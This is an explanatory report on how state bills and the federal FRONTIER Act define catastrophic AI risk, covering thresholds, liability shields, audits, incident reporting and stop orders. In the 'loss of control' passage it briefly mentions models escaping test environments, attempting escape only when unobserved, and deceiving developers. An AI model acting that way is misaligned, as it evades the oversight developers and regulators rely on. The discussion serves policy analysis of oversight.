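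The amendment would also require an annual compliance audit much like Illinois's and an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. Unlike the auditor, the evaluator would assess the danger directly, with access to the company's most capable models. It would have to state any disagreement with the company's risk report. A company with a lax threshold could therefore pass the audit and still get a highly critical evaluation. The evaluator would also examine whether the models could automate AI research and whether that ability increased catastrophic risk.

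The borrowed definition would matter more under such a regime. The evaluation must cover "each category of catastrophic risk", but the California wording was not written as a list of categories. The autonomy pathway alone combines cyberattacks with four crimes, and an evaluator would have to decide whether extortion needs a separate test. The definition would also limit the evaluation's scope. Lesser harms appear only in a clause directing the attorney general to explore licensing evaluators for injuries and damage "that do not meet the definition of catastrophic risk".

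The Massachusetts Senate passed the bill on July 23, according to its announcement, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026). Ryan (2026) confirms in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the bill included the 120-day evaluations. Ryan gives the bill's severity threshold as "at least 50 people" or $1 billion or more in damage, which is close to S. 2630's threshold of "more than" 50 people or "more than" $1 billion.

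Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both supported the Illinois law, disagreed about the Massachusetts bill. Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI argued that frequent evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers lawmakers feared. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison describes the difference in burden well, but a lighter audit could miss serious problems that a full evaluation would find. In Ryan's account, neither Anthropic's praise nor OpenAI's objection concerned the definition, and OpenAI wanted states to follow Illinois, which uses the same one.

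Whether the bill becomes law depends on the House and Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI provisions out of her original proposal. A House amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, proposed a chapter that opens with the same California wording. According to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026), the economic development bill was still with a six-member committee from both chambers in mid-November 2026, and the committee has until January 5, 2027, to agree on a text and get it passed. The amendment would start the audits and evaluations as early as January 1, so a deal reached near the deadline would have to postpone that date or give companies almost no time to prepare.

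### Utah: a second kind of risk, and a White House letter

Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. His announcement in Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, claimed the support of 90 percent of Utah voters. The bill used California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations but would also include a model exactly at the threshold.

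Utah's definition is in some ways better drafted than the original. It separates the size of the harm from how it happens. "Catastrophic loss" means the death or serious bodily injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, and "catastrophic risk" means a risk of contributing to such a loss by one of the three pathways. This makes it hard to mistake the threshold and the pathways for alternatives, as the Future of Privacy Forum did with California's text. The words "in a single incident" apply to the whole of "catastrophic loss", so they clearly cover deaths as well as property damage, while California's sentence is ambiguous on this point.

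The redrafting also introduced a flaw. In California's text the model gives assistance, commits the crime or evades control, but in Utah's the subject of those verbs is the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment", which cannot evade control. A court would presumably read the clause as California's drafters meant it.

Utah's one substantive change was to drop "expert-level" from the weapons pathway, so any assistance with a CBRN weapon would count if the other conditions were met. A model that helped a trained chemist with routine calculations might qualify in Utah but not in California. The effect is limited because Utah kept the exclusion for publicly accessible information and the requirement that a risk be foreseeable and material.

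Utah's list of reportable incidents was wider too. HB 286 required large frontier developers to report any theft or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, whether or not it led to the death or injury that California requires. They also had to report a loss of control that demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody was hurt. However, California's reporting duty covers all frontier developers, not only large ones.

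HB 286's biggest addition was a separate definition of "child safety risk", which didn't change the definition of catastrophic risk. It meant a material and foreseeable risk that a developer's chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm. The definition covered only chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and were foreseeably likely to attract minors. The bill would have required large frontier developers that ran such a chatbot to publish a child protection plan alongside their plan for catastrophic risks.

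The second definition has no casualty threshold, so harm to one child is enough. It also covers foundation models below the compute line if a frontier developer uses them in its chatbot. Fiefia could therefore address a common complaint about chatbots without lowering the 50-person threshold or adding a pathway. Didech's Illinois bill, *HB4705*, also requires a "public safety and child protection plan". The matching wording suggests a shared source but does not show what it was.

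Some of Utah's AI policy experts worried from the start that Fiefia's AI proposals would hold back progress and clash with the Trump administration, according to Deseret News (2026). The clash came on February 12, when the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes the letter, first reported by The Next Web, in which the office said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called it "an unfixable bill".

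The quoted sentence gives no reason and does not mention the definition. A better-worded definition would probably not have changed the administration's position. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined possible limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" laws. The word "unfixable" also suggests that the White House was not seeking amendments.

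A House committee had approved HB 286 without dissent, but the bill did not become law. Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate. LegiList's *HB 286* (2026) lists it as having passed the House but gives its last action as "House/ filed", so there is some doubt about where it stopped. Its failure is weak evidence against the definition, because Illinois enacted the same numbers and pathways five months after the letter.

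After the White House opposed his bill, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the June Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. He will enter the Utah Senate in 2027. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still treated his reintroducing the bill there as an open question. A federal law that displaces state rules could also block a new version.

### Minnesota and Virginia

A Minnesota bill from March 2026, HF 4532, uses the older term "critical harm" rather than California's "catastrophic risk", according to a summary on track.mn, a bill-tracking site. The bill also refers to an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", the kind of test that SB 1047 would have applied before a model's release, and it would let people harmed by AI sue for damages. SB 53 left out both the test and the right to sue.

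Virginia chose to study who should check AI developers before imposing a duty on them. Early versions of its Senate Bill 384 would have licensed independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems under government oversight. The enacted version instead directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study such a system, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who chairs a joint technology committee, said at the time that Trump's executive order stopped legislators from regulating AI in the 2026 session.

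By October, Hayes was promising regulation in 2027, according to Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026). He expected it to cover chatbots, children's online safety and privacy, none of which requires a definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature's research staff told his committee that the office that drafts Virginia's bills has "limited technology law expertise", and that hiring outside lawyers might be cheaper than building it up. If Virginia does regulate frontier models, copying a definition that three states have already enacted would be cheaper than either option.

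## A rival Illinois bill: severe harm as a limit on liability

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed Senate Bill 3444 (SB 3444) on February 4, 2026, in the same session that produced SB 315. SB 3444 used a severity threshold for the opposite purpose, to protect developers of frontier models from liability. They would not be liable for the worst harms their models cause if they published certain safety documents. OpenAI backed the bill, Anthropic opposed it, and it never received a committee vote.

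### What counts as a critical harm

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses the older term "critical harm", which it defines as "the death or serious injury of 100 or more people" or at least $1 billion in damages to property rights. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. The first is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or negligence if a human did it. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counts.

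The weapons clause describes one way of causing critical harm, rather than a third kind of critical harm alongside casualties and property damage. A chemical weapon that injured a dozen people and did little damage would therefore not qualify.

SB 3444's definition closely resembles that of New York's RAISE Act as first passed, with the same numerical thresholds and much the same pathways. It is slightly broader because it includes crimes of negligence, while New York's bill required at least gross negligence. Unlike California's definition, SB 3444's has no single-incident condition, no exclusion for publicly accessible information and no separate pathway for a model that evades control.

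The bill also covers more models and companies than SB 53's heaviest duties do. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if its computing cost more than $100 million. Any person or organization that has trained such a model, or started to, counts as a developer, regardless of revenue. A company that only builds products on someone else's model does not count as a developer, so it could still be sued even when the model's developer was protected.

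### The conditions for protection

A developer could not claim protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also need to have published and followed a safety and security protocol before releasing the model, and to have published a transparency report at release. The report would have to identify the model, summarize the results of the developer's risk assessments and describe what the developer did about any risks it found.

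The protocol resembles the framework SB 53 requires, although it covers seven topics rather than ten. The developer again chooses its own risk thresholds and may redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. The protocol must also describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model. But the bill requires the developer to have followed the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a developer that later neglected its monitoring plan could apparently keep its protection.

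Other provisions would make the conditions easier to meet. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated, either in its capabilities or in its risks of critical harm. A developer with a protocol similar to the one in the bill could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's requirements under Article 56 of its AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The bill would also treat a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework. If California's law fits that description, a company already complying with SB 53 could have gained protection in Illinois without writing new documents.

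A developer that published nothing would break no rule in the bill, but it would have no protection from lawsuits. Press accounts sometimes present these conditions as duties. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, describes the European and federal routes as requirements. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, writes that the bill requires a public safety plan but has no means of enforcing it. The only violation the bill defines is making a false or misleading statement when certifying a federal agreement to the attorney general, and it sets no penalty for that. By contrast, HB3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, backed its compulsory protocol with civil penalties.

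### Why the number works in opposite directions

SB 53 uses the severity threshold to define the risks a developer must manage and disclose, while SB 3444 uses it to define the harms for which a developer can avoid liability. Raising the threshold in SB 53 would leave companies with fewer risks to plan for, but raising it in SB 3444 would have protected them from liability for fewer disasters and exposed them to more lawsuits. Changes to the rest of the definition also have opposite effects under the two bills.

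| Change to the definition | Effect in SB 53 | Effect in SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the casualty number | Developers must plan for fewer risks | Victims can sue over more incidents |
| Lower the casualty number | Developers must plan for more risks | Victims can sue over fewer incidents |
| Add a pathway | Developers must plan for more risks | Victims can sue over fewer incidents |
| Require a single incident | Developers must plan for fewer risks | Victims can sue over more incidents |

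Because SB 3444 is a liability shield, its higher threshold of 100 makes it stricter on developers than California's number would. If Cunningham had copied California's number, his bill would have protected developers in more cases. A company that wanted the lightest burden would therefore prefer a low number in a law like SB 3444 and a high one in a law like California's.

The contrast is not quite complete, because SB 3444's definition also affects what developers plan for. To qualify for protection from liability, a developer must have a protocol that deals with the risk of critical harm, so a lower threshold would widen what the protocol had to cover. But this planning is optional, and a developer would do it to obtain that protection.

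Suppose a frontier model helps a terrorist make a nerve agent by giving him expert guidance that isn't available from public sources. He releases the agent in Chicago, killing 70 people but seriously injuring no one else and causing little property damage.

The 70 deaths exceed the threshold of more than 50 people in California's law. If the risk was foreseeable and material, a large developer's framework should have addressed it. The developer must also report the attack to the state. A developer that did everything the law requires would owe no penalty despite the deaths, and the families would keep any claims for damages they have under existing law.

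Under SB 3444, 70 deaths are too few to count as a critical harm, so the shield would not apply, regardless of what the developer had published. The families could sue under ordinary Illinois law, but they would have to prove their case, for instance by showing that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. The bill would not require the developer to report the attack or do anything else about it.

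Now suppose that the attack also seriously injured 30 people. Nothing important would change in California, where the harm was already above the threshold. In Illinois, the total would reach 100, and a developer that had met the conditions would be liable for the critical harm only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. If it had merely been careless, the 70 families would lose their claims. If courts awarded $2 million per victim, that developer would owe $198 million for 99 victims but nothing for 100.

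This sudden drop is the most serious flaw in the bill's design. A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing a very large disaster could ignore most of the victims' losses, even though such disasters are the most important to prevent. It would still have to consider its reputation and the chance that a court would find it reckless. But the bill created no compensation fund and required no insurance, so victims would have borne much of the loss.

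The threshold could also cause trouble in smaller cases. At the April hearing, Scott Wisor of Secure AI said that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide following chatbot use, according to Cutinello. Seven deaths are far below 100, but SB 3444 doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, so a company facing a hundred such lawsuits might argue that the deaths together were a critical harm. It would have to show that its chatbot's conduct met the other conditions, including that the same conduct would be a crime if a human did it, and a court might well reject the argument.

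### OpenAI's support and the replies

Cunningham presented SB 3444 on April 9, 2026, to the Senate's subcommittee on AI and social media, which he chaired. Cutinello calls the bill an OpenAI initiative. Munis reports that OpenAI told *Wired* the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use them. The company also told Munis that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework.

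Part of the bill matches a request that OpenAI had already made in California. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom about the state's plans for AI regulation, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025). SB 3444 offers the same two routes. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to evaluations with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, so it could probably have used either route with little extra work. Lehane did not ask for a shield against lawsuits, but he warned against a liability regime that would drive smaller developers and startups out of California.

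Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the shield, which would not cover reckless or intentional conduct or harms below the threshold. But it would cover negligence, often the most practical ground for suing a company that has caused harm by accident. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, Senator Edly-Allen's bill requiring safety and child protection plans.

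Legal scholars also objected that the shield would excuse too much misconduct. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when the law assigns liability for highly dangerous activities, so requiring victims to show intent or recklessness sets "the bar very low" for developers. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

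The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made a better argument for limiting liability, although its testimony did not mention SB 3444. Pensyl (2026), in *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, told the subcommittee that products liability can punish a company that took every reasonable precaution, and that it suits AI poorly because outcomes depend heavily on how others use the system. This is a fair objection to holding developers responsible for every catastrophe involving their models, but it does not support SB 3444, which would also protect developers that failed to take reasonable precautions. Pensyl accepted that a duty of care, which requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, could encourage responsible development.

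In May, OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", in testimony that Transformer obtained. She said the company had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. She added that OpenAI had said nothing about the safe harbor, and that some people had taken its silence for approval.

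The 2025 letter to Newsom makes it plausible that OpenAI cared about aligning the rules. The rest of the explanation is harder to accept. The shield is the bill's central provision, and the protocol, the transparency report and the European and federal routes are ways to qualify for it. Without the shield, a developer would have no legal reason to take any of these steps. OpenAI could have asked Cunningham to turn the conditions into duties, but Niedermeyer mentions no such request in the quoted testimony.

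OpenAI then backed SB 315, as Anthropic did. Wisor told Transformer that it was "very good" for two leading developers to support third-party audits. SB 315 doesn't let private individuals sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but it also has no liability shield like SB 3444's.

SB 3444 stayed in committee while the Senate extended its deadline three times, from March 27 to May 22, and on May 22 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), Edly-Allen's earlier bill on catastrophic risk, went back on the same day under the same rule, so the move was probably not a judgment on SB 3444 itself. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, shows no later progress for SB 3444. The bill will lapse when the current General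 Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive it.

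## The federal version: from the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want to write the states' definition of catastrophic risk into federal law. On June 4, 2026, they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered AI's effects on workers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as cosponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as referred to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology.

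The June draft appeared eight days after the Illinois House passed SB 315. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, said the timing was probably no coincidence. The sponsors were open about what they had borrowed, so the source doesn't have to be inferred from the wording, as it did with Michigan's bill. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize leading frontier safety laws" and named those of California, New York and Illinois (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)).

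In those three states, the definition determines what a developer must assess and disclose. The FRONTIER Act would also have outside organizations use it to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model if that risk was imminent. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in much of the same area.

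### What the bill copied and what it reworded

The federal definition is in section 2 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill as introduced.

| Element | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | "A foreseeable and material risk" | Same |
| Developer's part | Its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will "materially contribute" to the harm | Same |
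| Casualties | "More than 50 people" dead or seriously injured | Same |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | Same |
| Incident | "From a single incident" | Same |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" | "Assistance that is not publicly available" |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four, "or cyber weapon" |
| Autonomous conduct | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | The same acts, with no meaningful human "oversight or intervention" |
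| Evading control | Of the developer or user | Same |
| Exclusions | Publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Same |
| Lost share value | Excluded in a separate section | Excluded in the definition of "property" |

The bill keeps the severity thresholds unchanged and still does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Moving the exclusion for lost share value into the definition of "property" makes no practical difference. Dropping "supervision" from the autonomy pathway probably makes no difference either, because a person who supervises a model is also overseeing it.

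The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident. A developer would therefore have had to consider harm that builds up over many events. For example, a model acting on its own could have carried out thousands of small thefts that together passed $1 billion. The July bill restores the single-incident condition, so such losses count only if a court treats the thefts as one incident. It also puts a comma before "arising from a single incident", which supports the reading that the condition covers casualties as well as property damage.

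The new text describes help with weapons as "not publicly available" rather than "expert-level", so an assessor has to find out whether people could have got the help elsewhere, not how good it is. If a model tells a would-be poisoner why his particular batch failed, the answer might be well below expert level but could still count under the federal text because nobody has published it. If a textbook explained the same fault, the exclusion for public information would probably apply.

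The phrase also fits badly with that exclusion, which does not let a developer excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot. The weapons pathway has no such limit. Read literally, it would treat a certain kind of help with nerve agents as "publicly available" once one popular chatbot had given it, and other models could then give it too. A developer might even argue that releasing its own model to the public made the model's help publicly available.

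A court would probably reject that last argument, because accepting it would leave the pathway with almost nothing to cover. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill describes the help as "not otherwise publicly available". That wording would also defeat the argument, but the bill doesn't include the word "otherwise". The summary also gives the casualty threshold as "50+", while the bill sets it at more than 50.

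Adding cyber weapons is probably the most important change to the definition. In California, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Under the federal text, help in developing or releasing a cyber weapon counts even if a human hacker is in charge throughout, as long as the other conditions are met. The change fits Trahan's reasons for supporting the June draft. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), she wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support it. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". A program built to shut down a power grid presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers a method of exploiting one software flaw or a tool that security researchers use to test their own systems.

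### Which developers and which incidents

The bill sets duties for three classes of developer. A frontier developer, for which the threshold is still 10^26 operations, must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, register with the Commerce Department and commission an annual compliance audit much like Illinois's. A very large frontier developer must also hire a licensed organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

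The two upper tiers depend on both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates. The large tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. The very large tier raises those thresholds to $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute blog post comparing the June and July texts, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies.

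| Provision | SB 53 | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Computing power only | Computing power, and revenue above $50 million | Computing power only |
| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months |
| Theft of weights, or loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without injury | Reportable without injury |
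| Deception by a model | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not listed | Same as SB 53 |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

The Canary Institute post praises the removal of the revenue requirement for frontier developers. Under the June draft, a company with billions from investors and no sales could have trained frontier models without any of these duties. The post calls this the "Ilya loophole", after the founder of Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded company that publishes very little about its work. The July bill only partly closes the loophole. A company with no revenue would now have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it still would not count as a large frontier developer, however much it spent. It would therefore not need a framework for catastrophic risk, even if its model was as dangerous as any other.

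The changes also mean that the federal bill and the state laws classify different companies as large. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the federal bill but not in California. The reverse would be true of a firm with $1 billion in annual revenue that had spent $300 million on AI.

The definition of "critical safety incident" is wider than the states'. It covers unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights, and any "loss of control" of such a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The state laws require a report of these events only if they cause death or bodily injury. The other two kinds of incident, materialized harm and deception by a model, are unchanged.

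The bill doesn't define "loss of control". In its post, the Canary Institute interprets the term as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, so every escape would require a federal report within 72 hours. The institute welcomes this but points out that a company can reduce the number of reports either by training a model not to attempt escapes or by inadvertently training it to attempt them only when nobody is watching. It wants the sponsors to write its interpretation into the text. Otherwise, a developer that noticed an escape and shut the model down within minutes could say that it had never lost control.

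The post also argues that the reports would tell the government too little. A developer would have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. Anything more would depend on later regulations. The bill gives the Commerce Department no power to demand documents or compel testimony. The post contrasts this with American aviation, where one system collects confidential reports and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can issue subpoenas. The comparison is fair because a developer has the most reason to leave things out when an incident is embarrassing.

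The bill is weaker than the June draft in one respect, because it drops the draft's protection for employees of AI companies who report violations of federal AI law. The post calls the omission odd because the bill creates a confidential channel through which employees could report incidents but would not stop employers from firing them for using it.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

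The federal bill would set a standard for how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, which the state laws leave to each large developer. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both.

In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office already lists the term. The standard applied to every large frontier developer in that draft, but the July bill applies it only to very large ones.

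One way to apply the test is to multiply the size of each possible benefit or harm by its probability and compare the totals. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits over a year and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will contribute to an attack killing 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths. If the assessor values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $100 million, far less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the attack would kill 10 million people instead, the expected toll at the same probability is 10,000 deaths and the expected loss is $100 billion. The developer would then need safeguards that cut the risk by more than 80 percent.

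The bill sets no value for a life, no method for estimating probabilities and no rule on whose benefits count. An assessor who gave extreme disasters extra weight could apply the test more strictly than the arithmetic above, and one who counted the developer's profits as benefits could apply it more leniently. Either result would depend heavily on the estimated probability of an event that has never happened.

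The wording of "catastrophic risk" also skews the comparison toward benefits. Benefits of every size count, but harms count only if they exceed the severity thresholds and come about through one of the three pathways. Time saved on routine office work would count as a benefit, but an attack likely to kill 40 people would not count as a harm, and neither would a large number of separate frauds. A threshold meant to keep minor dangers out of a safety framework would therefore make models look better than they are.

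The test also compares totals, rather than weighing the benefit of each additional safeguard against its cost. In the first example, a cheap filter that halved the chance of an attack would save five expected lives, but the model would pass without it. The assessor's report must recommend the corrective actions "necessary to achieve" acceptable levels, and in this example none would be necessary.

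A test of this general kind is reasonable because any capable model may carry some risk of contributing to a disaster, and a rule that allowed none could amount to a ban. The federal test at least lets an outsider conclude that a company's safeguards are too weak, which an auditor in Illinois cannot do. The independent evaluators proposed in Massachusetts could criticize a company's safeguards, but the bill gives them no comparable standard to apply.

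The Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations, like those Virginia is studying, to do the judging. Each would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would report at least every six months on a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models the developer uses only internally. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the organization would then have a week to judge whether that response was adequate. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report.

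The bill does not directly require the developer to reach an acceptable level or to carry out the recommendations. The penalties of up to $1 million a day are for failures such as not hiring an assessor, denying it access or misrepresenting the facts in a response. The department could go further by regulation, because its licensing rules must cover the circumstances "mandating corrective action". The bill puts the strongest direct pressure on the assessors, who lose their licenses if models they verified fall short of the standard, unless they had identified the problem and the developer ignored their advice.

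The bill also uses the definition to protect these organizations from lawsuits. A licensed organization would be immune from claims for losses caused when a catastrophic risk materializes in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The threshold works much as it did in Illinois's SB 3444. Victims' families could try to sue a careless assessor if a model's attack killed 40 people, but not if it killed 60. The developer would not get this immunity.

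### Orders to stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state law built on California's definition includes such a power, and the sponsors' summary of the June draft does not list one.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would need to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most.

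To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order, with written findings, while the provisional order is still in force. If the developer waited ten days to ask for a hearing and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days of the provisional order would remain. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only based on new findings. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk is no longer imminent.

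An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order stated otherwise, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. But except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days and never get a ruling on whether the order was justified. Under Michigan's bill, by contrast, the attorney general would need a judge's approval before stopping anything.

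The Secretary's power to stop a model would depend heavily on the word "imminent", which the bill defines poorly. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk is already a risk of future harm. If a model poses a foreseeable and material risk of a mass-casualty attack sometime in the next ten years, that risk is arguably present today. On this reading, the Secretary could stop any model that poses a catastrophic risk. The procedures refer to cases where the danger leaves no time for notice, which suggests that the drafters meant something narrower. A definition that required the harm, rather than the risk, to be close would remove the doubt.

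The borrowed wording therefore matters much more here than in the state laws. If California officials and a developer disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand danger is "material", they are disagreeing about what belongs in a published document, whereas under section 8 the same disagreement could decide whether a company may run its main product.

Section 8 also limits the government. No federal official other than the Secretary, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The limit applies only to dangers that meet the definition. An agency that already had the power to act against a danger to 40 people could do so without following section 8, but it would have to leave a danger of 60 deaths to the Secretary.

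In its post, the Canary Institute considers the procedural protections genuine and approves of covering internal use, because companies often run their most capable models internally before release. But it doubts that the Commerce Department would learn of a danger in time. Only very large developers would have to retain a verification organization, which must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Other developers' incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have no duty to pass them on to the Secretary. The institute also notes that the Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary at any time and that the bill provides no money for the office. The June draft would have put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge and authorized $100 million a year for it.

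### Who could change the numbers

The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for frontier models by regulation, along with the revenue and spending thresholds for the two upper tiers. The bill gives no such power over the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, so only Congress could change those. The Under Secretary must consider inflation, among other factors, when setting the revenue and spending thresholds, but the $1 billion damage threshold would lose value over time, as it will in the state laws.

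The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set each one where it will best capture the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a dangerous model needed just 10^25 operations, it would fall outside the act, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. The Canary Institute wants the sponsors to reverse this rule and allow decreases.

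The June draft, by contrast, would have required the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to recommend each year whether to update key definitions, starting by January 1, 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists these definitions as "frontier developer," "frontier model," and "large developer." California's Department of Technology reviews similar definitions every year, and neither list includes "catastrophic risk." Cato adds that the provisions on the center would have expired after three years, which would have left time for perhaps two rounds of recommendations.

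Trahan's office wrote in its FAQ on the draft that the Secretary of Commerce could make rules "updating key statutory definitions". The Future of Privacy Forum mentions only recommendations on the definitions and a general power to make rules implementing the act. If the office was right, the July bill reduced the Commerce Department's control over the definitions. Either way, the bill replaced recommendations that could have broadened or narrowed the law's reach with a power that can only narrow it.

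The department could still influence how the definition is applied. The bill requires it to issue, within 180 days, minimum standards for developers' frameworks and for independent assessments. Those standards could, for example, specify tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, or a probability above which a risk deserves attention. They could not change the statute, but they would give developers a common understanding of "material" that the state laws don't provide.

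### How people received the proposals

The June draft divided both its natural supporters and its likely opponents. LawAI called it the best attempt to design a federal framework. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an earlier post by the Canary Institute writer, called it the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin praised the draft for replacing "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" with a national standard (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

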